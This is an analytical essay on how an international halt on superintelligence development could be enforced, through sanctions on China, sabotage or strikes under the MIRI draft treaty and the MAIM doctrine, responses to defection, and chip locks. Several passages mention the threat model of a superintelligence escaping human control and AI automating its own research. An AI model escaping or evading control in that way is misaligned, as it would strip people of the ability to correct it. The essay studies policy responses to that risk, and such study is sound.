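The trade truce between the United States and China has held because each depends on the other. In September 2026, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a return of the Chinese export controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighters. China has since extended its pause on separate curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China is holding retaliation in reserve while it watches how Washington enforces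 the new chip rules. On November 20, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said China must ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider extending the trade agreement beyond January 10, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). Washington's need for these shipments leaves it in a weak position to threaten China.

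The United States has already softened its policy under this pressure. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the relaxation of chip controls in late 2025 to fear of trade disruption. The Australian Financial Review's *The Trump-Xi Truce Shows Who Really Holds the Leverage* (2025) says the United States has formidable advantages, including wealthy allies and control of key technologies, but that the administration repeatedly undermines them. China could reasonably expect the United States to drop a threat to sharply restrict trade once American factories began to close.

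There are some good answers to this objection. China would also suffer in a trade war, and the Straits Times says Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a leadership congress in 2027. The United States is paying for new mines and magnet plants, although a large plant planned by the American producer MP Materials isn't due to open until 2028. Allies matter more in the short run. The United States bought only about 11% of China's exports in 2025, but together with the European Union, Japan and South Korea it bought roughly a third. A joint threat would be much more serious if they could agree on it, but each of them also needs Chinese magnets.

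### A state that expects to win

Even a joint threat of sanctions might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to repay every loss. Suppose sanctions cost China 6% of its annual output for two years, a total of 12% of a year's output. If superintelligence then doubled its output, China would recover the loss in about six weeks. Even if China saw only a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected gain would cover the loss in a little over a year. China might also expect other countries to lift the sanctions once it had superintelligence, because they would want the technology.

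Trade pressure works better on a government that isn't sure it wants to race for superintelligence. In the earlier game, deterring a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% takes a penalty worth half the prize, but if the state puts the risk at 9%, a tenth of the prize is enough. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible should also take fairly little to persuade, since it expects a small prize. A government that believes superintelligence is close, valuable and safe is the hardest to deter and also the most likely to build it.

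However, leaders also consider how a penalty would affect them personally. Closed factories and unemployment would hurt them now, while the benefits of superintelligence would come later and might go to their successors. A penalty can therefore deter a leadership that fears unrest or faces a party congress, even if the country as a whole would gain by defying the halt. It can also make the leadership more defiant if the public blames the foreign countries that imposed it.

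Sanctions may also work too slowly. The European Union's oil embargo on Iran took effect in July 2012, together with tougher American sanctions, and Iran agreed to an interim deal 16 months later, in November 2013, which is fast for sanctions. By the estimates above, China would need only about six months to catch up if the United States halted alone. A holdout with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 13 months if it could keep buying chips and 25 months if it couldn't. Sanctions that worked as quickly as those on Iran would therefore be in time only against the holdout that couldn't buy chips. Trade penalties against a secret project can't begin until somebody finds the project.

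Members could pass the necessary laws before the halt starts, so that tariffs and bank restrictions apply automatically. Penalties would then begin some months sooner, but they would take just as long to work. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia went on fighting for years.

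## Sabotage and military force against a holdout

A holdout with enough chips may finish a dangerous training run before sanctions persuade its government to stop. In that case, the halt's members must either let the project continue or stop it by force.

### What the MIRI draft permits

The MIRI draft openly allows force. MIRI summarises the steps as sanctions, then cyber interdiction, then seizing or disabling the hardware. The draft calls the forcible steps "protective actions". A member may take them if it has credible evidence that anyone is building, or is about to build, superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

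Sabotage or military force could target parties, non-parties and states that have withdrawn. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough that other parties will wait for a ruling before acting. The procedure covers only disputes between parties, so a non-party lacks this protection.

A member that attacks must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The council led by the United States and China reviews every action, but the attacker doesn't need its permission, and each of the two could presumably veto a finding against itself. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified action. That would reassure the United States if China struck a data centre in a third country, but the promise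 wouldn't bind the third country if it had never joined.

The draft bases all this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how long before an attack a state may act. Similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think it may be the only way to deter a government that wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence, and because written limits make the right harder to abuse.

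### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they sign any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

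A rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone if it escaped control, and could let the rival dominate everyone else if it didn't. Either risk gives other states reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to start one. The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

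Under MAIM, states could keep developing AI as long as nobody made a bid for dominance, so it is not a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They reject a voluntary moratorium because they think a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". The MIRI draft includes both, so that criticism doesn't apply to it.

Both schemes need the same four things in order to work:

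| Requirement | MIRI draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A visible target | Large clusters of chips outside monitoring | Large data centres, and what their owners are doing in them |
| A recognised trigger | Breach of limits on training, chips or research | AI that does AI research without human help |
| Time to strike | Before a forbidden project succeeds | Before AI research by machines produces superintelligence |
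| A believed threat | Members agree in advance that force is legitimate | Each state fears for its own survival |

### Reaching enough of the hardware

A data centre as large as Amazon's at New Carlisle is easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend such a site against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Other states would probably notice the digging and have years to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty 30 years later.

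Dispersing the chips is cheaper. It slows training, but one attack then reaches less of the hardware. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because developers can restore a saved copy of the model and may contain an attack before it spreads. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of its possible targets.

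Destroying the same percentage of AI chips would achieve little. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips on the first day of a 100-day training run, the remaining chips would finish the run about 12 days late. To make a one-month run take a year longer, the attacker would have to destroy about 92% of them. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

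*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in.

### Agreeing on what sets off an attack

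Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM has no trigger as clear. Hendrycks's suggested trigger is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a country could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack.

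Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that, under most projections, such a process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a trigger doesn't have to be precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

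Events in 2026 support Abecassis's worry about gradual change. Amodei attributes a drastic speed-up since the summer to AI's growing part in its own development, yet neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have publicly threatened the other's laboratories over it. Both governments may think AI is still short of the point at which they would respond, but neither has said where that point is.

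Outsiders would also struggle to see a country approach the line. Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was racing ahead, or they might miss a new design that needed few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If each side fears the other will attack first, both have a reason to attack early.

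Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by having rivals discuss triggers and accept inspections. They are right that a secret race would be frightening even without a doctrine of sabotage. But Arnold points out that a state trying to avoid sabotage has good reason to conceal its progress, which makes mistakes more likely. Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but can't make a precise threat until inspections show them what their rivals are doing.

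His solution is to set the trigger much earlier, at the building of chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. The MIRI draft does something similar with its limits on clusters and training runs. But an early trigger makes the threat harder to believe. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the compute the draft allows for a training run and did no obvious harm. A government might doubt that anyone would start a war over another model of that size. It would take the threat more seriously if the project were close to superintelligence, but by then its rivals might not know what to look for or have time to act.

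### Whether losing the project is enough of a penalty

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it stops or its rivals destroy the project, so it may as well keep going.

In the earlier two-state game, a state that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% expected to gain 0.5 by running alone. Suppose sabotage succeeds 90% of the time and leaves the state exactly where it would have been if it had halted. Its expected gain from running falls to 0.05, which still beats halting. But if the state also loses more than about 0.06 when its attempt fails, in wasted money or destroyed equipment, it does better to halt. The objection is therefore strongest when a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but a modern data centre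 costs billions.

The MIRI draft lets members keep their chips and use them for permitted work under inspection. If a state broke the rules and an attack destroyed its data centres, it would lose that work too. Under a full shutdown, the chips would be idle anyway, so the threat to destroy them would be weaker.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals attacked only the riskiest ones. They reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence, though two rivals could each make this argument about the other.

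### What force achieved in Iran

Scher and colleagues treat the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for protective actions, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt an Iranian bomb. The programme has been hit by a major cyberattack, a short bombing campaign and a war.

| Attack | Estimated delay | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Up to two years, though some experts saw little effect | About 89% of the centrifuges |
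| Strikes of June 2025 | From a few months to two years | Probably much of the highly enriched uranium |
| War begun in February 2026 | No agreed figure | Possibly enough uranium for 10 bombs |

The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet together. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials privately estimated it had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack. However, Stuxnet didn't start a war, and the delay overlapped with the sanctions that helped bring about the 2013 interim deal.

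In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and other sites. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

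The damage has lasted longer this time. In late October 2026, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites hit in either year, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Iran may still have enough uranium for up to 10 bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). In August, experts quoted by Ynet's Hebrew edition thought Iran could make a bomb in less than a year.

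The attacks also left inspectors unable to monitor the programme. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium when the bombing began in June 2025. A year later the IAEA had no information about the stockpile, according to a confidential report described in Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, calling this a "serious proliferation concern". A halt could face the same problem if a country responded to an attack on one data centre by expelling inspectors from all the others.

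The attacks' effect on Iran's will is harder to judge. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. A year later it signed a preliminary deal to end the war, and Grossi said that its pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification, as Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports. Iran had made such pledges for years, so this one is weak evidence of a change of heart. By November, members of its parliament were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Among other countries that were attacked, Iraq began a larger secret programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, while Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

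Force might delay an AI programme for longer than a nuclear one, because Iran could make its own centrifuges, whereas most holdouts couldn't replace their chips if the coalition controlled the supply. But a trained model is even easier to save than uranium, since it is only a file. Bombing could therefore stop a holdout from training its next model, but it would be unlikely to eliminate one it already had.

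Iran's experience also raises doubts about the draft's promise of limited force. The 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A government that saw missiles heading for its data centres might not believe an attacker who said the chips were the only target.

### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but nine states have them: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States and China also have most of the world's AI compute.

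Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks fear of escalation would similarly discourage China from attacking American data centres, especially if Washington had promised to retaliate.

One analyst estimates about a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage would work between the United States and China. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are one person's judgments, but they suggest that a halt shouldn't depend on force between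 nuclear powers.

Nuclear weapons don't make a country immune to attack. Ukraine damaged Russian long-range bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries had already been at war for years, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less provocative than missiles, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite an American warning that some could bring a nuclear response. An attack on a data centre's power supply that also blacked out a city might look like one of those.

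Rivals could instead agree in advance on a way to stop each other's chips. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, and Scher and colleagues suggest kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Either would be far less dangerous than a missile strike, but only a state that had joined the halt would install one. Against a nuclear-armed state that never joined, the coalition would have to rely mainly on chip controls, trade and persuasion.

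### Whether a halt without an army is naive

Buterin's soft pause has no provision for military force. Coinlive, relaying the Chinese outlet PANews, reports that one critic called it naive to expect a 90 to 99% cut in world compute without military enforcement. Buterin agreed the task was daunting but thought it easier than other pauses, because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the key decisions before the dangerous period began. A defector would then need months of preparation to manufacture new chips, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

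This is a good answer for a country that has only locked chips and can't make others. It is weaker for China, which makes its own chips. Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory is about 120,000 H100-equivalents a year. Six months of that output, made without locks, could in theory finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks, so China would need roughly eight months in all. That would give other states some warning, but they would still have to decide how to respond. The answer also doesn't cover chips already sold without locks.

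Katzke and Futerman think that fear of conflict may be enough to enforce a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break any treaty that isn't backed by force. They disagree partly about how frightened governments are. States that dread superintelligence need little threatening, but a holdout probably doesn't dread it.

### The risk of war and the risk it would prevent

MIRI considers a single uncontrolled superintelligence worse than nuclear war. Yudkowsky therefore argued in his 2023 article that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

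Suppose a holdout's project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike would halve that chance. If nuclear war is half as bad as the catastrophe, the strike is worthwhile only if it has less than a 20% chance of starting one. For a government that puts the danger from the project at 2%, the limit falls to 2%. If there is only an even chance that the target is a dangerous project, both limits halve. Striking a holdout without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies could meet this test fairly easily, although it would still kill people and might start a conventional war. Striking China or the United States would be very hard to justify without both strong evidence and a high estimate of the danger.

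The calculation also assumes that someone uses the delay to make AI safer. Delaney adds that people will disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the control problem, and how much they would dislike a future shared with the rival power. Someone who thinks control is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some strikes, while someone who expects nuclear winter would prioritize avoiding escalation.

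Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage, and low under an international halt. Both work at MIRI, which favours a halt. The low rating fits a halt that nearly every state has joined. If a nuclear-armed state stayed out and the members tried to stop it by force, the situation would look much like the one Barnett and Scher rate as high-risk.

Some RAND researchers would rather avoid such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI without racing or restricting it. This makes sense if the main danger is a rival with better weapons, because a country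 can defend itself against those or deter their use. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls, the danger that leads MIRI to accept force as a last resort.

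## What complying states do when someone defects

If a state defects, the complying states could keep to the halt, switch their own chips back on, or attack the defector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists possible responses to a serious violation, including ceasing to comply in turn, imposing sanctions, withdrawing security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and attacking.

How complying states are expected to respond can affect whether anyone cheats at all. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from cheating.

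### Four replies

Suppose a defector has started a forbidden project, and the payoffs are those of the earlier game, with victory worth 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9. If a complying state restarts, we assume that one of the two will certainly build superintelligence and that each is equally likely to be first. The table shows how likely the defector must be to succeed on its own before restarting becomes the better choice.

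| Risk of catastrophe if the defector runs alone | Restart if a second runner adds no danger | Restart if a second runner adds 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 32% | Above 96% |
| 10% | Above 50% | Never |
| 20% | Above 69% | Never |
| 30% | Above 79% | Never |

Other states should usually stay halted if the defector is small. A project with 2,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run with today's algorithms. That leaves time to negotiate and cut off its chip supply, while restarting millions of chips elsewhere would add far more danger than the project does.

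Resuming at once makes sense against a large defector that is close to success, if the complying state thinks its own restart would add little danger. But governments have sometimes been slow to respond to violations. Scher and colleagues note that the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. It had first publicly accused Russia five years earlier, in 2014. An AI project with a six-month breakout time would have finished long before such a response.

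A leader that has halted has some time to decide how to respond if a follower defects. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. In this model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops.

During that time the leader could resume in part, for example by raising its limit on training runs in steps to stay just ahead. This is less dangerous than a full race, but Gan finds that the follower still overtakes the leader if the follower's own research advances faster, unless the leader finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower would need to catch up later. The leader's new models would also give the defector something to copy again.

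Escalating through sanctions or force makes sense for a state that thinks restarting its own AI development is too dangerous. If it puts the risk at 20% when only the defector is running and 30% if it restarts too, it never gains by restarting, so it has to stop the defector or hope that the defector's project fails. Sanctions take longer than force, and both work better against a defector with few chips and no nuclear weapons.

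### When the careful stop and the reckless continue

MIRI concedes that a partial halt mainly stops the careful developers. A critic could conclude that careful states should restart as soon as anyone defects, because it would be better for one of them to win than for a defector to.

Suppose a reckless defector would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeded, and a careful state would have a 20% chance. If the careful state restarts, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 28%. If it stays halted, the risk is 60% multiplied by the defector's chance of success. Staying halted is therefore safer if that chance is below about 47%.

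So the critic is right if the reckless defector will probably succeed, but not if its chance of success is small. The calculation also assumes that the careful state stays careful under pressure, and that by winning it prevents the defector from building superintelligence later. If competition doubled the careful state's risk to 40%, restarting would be safer only if the defector's chance of success were above about 73%.

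If a project is secret, complying states may not know whether anyone has defected. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The thresholds in the table still apply, but a government has to multiply the defector's chance of success by the chance that the project exists. A government that is 80% sure of a secret project, and gives it a 50% chance of success, puts the chance that a rival will build superintelligence at 40%. If a second project adds no danger, the government should stay halted if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and restart if it puts the risk at 5%. Suspicion alone is therefore most likely to end a halt when the government that has it isn't very worried about superintelligence.

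An inspection could settle whether a state has defected, but the MIRI draft requires the whole Executive Council to agree to a challenge inspection. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could presumably block an inspection of its own sites, though the other could learn something from the refusal.

### When the threat to restart deters

The threat to restart works on a state that prefers a mutual halt to a mutual race. In the earlier game, a state that puts the risk at 5% expects 0.5 from running alone and −0.45 from a race, so it should comply if it sees more than about a 53% chance that its rival will find out and restart in time. A state that puts the risk at 2% expects 0.80 from running alone and −0.18 from a race, so that chance has to be above about 82%.

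Iklé called this kind of response "restorative", because it only returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his description of the cheat's reasoning: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé thought the injured state had to show it was ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of military competition. For a complying state, the equivalent might be a crash AI programme larger than the one it had halted, which would frighten the defector but also raise the risk of catastrophe.

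The threat to restart is least believable when it comes from the states that fear superintelligence most. If restarting would make such a state worse off, the defector can ignore the threat. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to enforce a halt, but argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce it. This is a good argument for expecting sanctions or an attack, which could reduce the danger those leaders fear, but a poor one for expecting a restart, which could increase it.

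Safety research during the halt could make the threat to restart more believable. Gan's scenario assumes that a year's pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. These figures are illustrative, but a state that believed something similar would be more willing to restart. Its rival would also be more tempted to break the halt alone.

The threat to restart is also more useful to the side with more chips, so an American restart should worry China more than a Chinese restart would worry the United States.

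### Checking the rules or building them into chips

Chip design affects how quickly a state can respond to a defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers AI chips with a tamper-resistant security processor that could block forbidden work and prove to outsiders what the chip had computed.

Under a verification-only agreement, the processors report what the chips do but don't restrict it. Any government can suddenly start breaking the rules, but once the others detect this, they can immediately do the same.

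Under a rule-locked agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, such as training above a certain size. Members can change the rules only if all or most of them sign the new ones. No government can leave immediately on its own, and one that makes its own chips can leave only gradually, by producing chips without the lock.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies only on verification would probably be more stable than one that locks chips, though the locks seem safer. A state might secretly look for a way around the locks and find a software flaw that frees a huge number of chips at once. When its rivals found out, their own chips would still be locked, and the state could keep its head start by refusing to sign new rules that would release them.

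In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0. A state does better by defecting if W(1−d)f is greater than 1, where W is the value of winning, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and f is the first defector's chance of winning a race that doesn't. If W is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement holds as long as f is below 74%.

For example, suppose an immediate reply keeps f at 60% under an agreement that only verifies compliance, while a secret way around the locks raises f to 85% under an agreement that uses them. Defecting is then worth 0.81 under the agreement without locks and 1.15 under the one with locks, so only the agreement without locks holds.

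The limit on f falls to 56% if W is 2, which leaves room for hardly any head start. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to human rivals than suffer a catastrophe, and that this could make defection more tempting than in their model. (They also write that no head start makes defection pay once d exceeds 1/W. Their own inequality gives 1−1/W, which is a third instead of two-thirds when W is 1.5.)

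An agreement that relied only on verification would be dangerous if a breakthrough could let a state win outright or do catastrophic damage by breaking the rules briefly on a large scale, before anyone could respond. Locks would be more stable in that case. With almost continuous verification, the state might have to finish within "a matter of hours", which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in April 2025.

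The world has many more chips now. Five million connected H100-equivalents could in theory complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 14 hours. But a single run would be decisive only if the developers already knew how to build superintelligence and could use it almost immediately.

If chips have no locks, a sudden collapse of the agreement is more dangerous, because every member has unrestricted chips ready for forbidden work. Fear of a race to do that work may help hold the agreement together.

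A small breach needn't end either kind of agreement. A state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while, although finding one secret data centre would make other members suspect there were more. If chips needed licences that had to be renewed regularly, and a government said some of its chips had gone missing, the other members could refuse to renew the licences for those chips.

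### Whether to keep the chips

A state can answer a defection by restarting only if it still has working chips. Dismantling the world's AI chips would greatly lengthen the breakout time for a state that had kept none. But it would also leave complying states unable to restart in response to anyone who had hidden chips.

Suppose China hides 75,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 39 days. If the United States still has about 36 million, it can restart them and soon overtake the secret project. If both countries have destroyed every chip they declared, the hidden chips may be the largest stock in the world, and the United States can respond only with sanctions or force. Keeping chips intact therefore makes a halt more stable when large hidden stocks are likely, but dismantling them is safer when inspectors can find nearly everything.

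Keeping the chips becomes more dangerous if their number grows. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months after two years. Once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, deterring a secret breach requires more monitoring than the two countries would willingly pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, which is still well short of the five-year pause that Plan A proposes.

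Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The world's compute grew only 2.6-fold in the past year, so a real agreement might last longer than the one in his example. A cap on chip production would extend it further.

Reducing the number of chips may not be enough if members keep AI that can automate AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that breakout could then take very little time, even with limited compute. Governments might have to delete their most capable systems and return to weaker ones, but it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

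### Leaving and ending the agreement

A complying state might prefer to leave the agreement lawfully before restarting its chips. Under the MIRI draft, this is almost useless as a response to defection, because during the 12 months' notice the state would lose the large clusters it wanted to restart.

The draft lists more monitoring or restrictions, loss of hardware, sanctions and protective actions as responses to a violation. Members could raise the limit on training runs instead, but a defector on the Executive Council could veto that. General treaty law allows states to suspend a treaty after another party's material breach, but the accused government would probably deny the breach.

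Scher and colleagues deliberately made their agreement difficult to leave, because one departure to race for superintelligence could lead to others. They mention the stronger barrier of putting important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. He imagines a non-party that has acquired enough chips to roughly match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. But a member that wanted to race could also use the withdrawal clause to leave with its chips. Finke would omit the clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

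Members also need to know when a halt will end if nobody defects. Finke compares conditions for relaxing the limits by how well they track the real danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify that they have been met, and how well they have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
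| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No recent accidents or misuse involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A shared global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws in exceptional circumstances | Low | High | Low | Medium |
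| Conditions to be written later | – | High | – | Medium |

He gives accuracy the most weight, which favours waiting for progress in safety and preparedness. But nobody has agreed on how much progress is enough, so he recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

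The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its limits only after researchers have spent years solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence. This could keep the halt in force for decades. Finke's agreement does expire, so a government that wanted to race could wait for the end date and refuse to extend it.

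### New START

The history of New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, includes a partial response to a breach. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging that the United States was not complying. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension.

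Russia said it would stay within the limits but refused inspections and stopped sharing data. The United States called Russia's suspension of the treaty invalid and withheld much of its own data in return, but it also promised to respect the limits. This response matched the breach without starting an open arms race, and the limits remained in place for three more years. However, American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was observing them. That uncertainty was tolerable because a few extra warheads would not have been decisive. It may be less tolerable under an AI halt, since a few months of secret training might be decisive.

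New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. An AI halt with a fixed end date could also lapse without anyone defecting if its members couldn't agree on a replacement.
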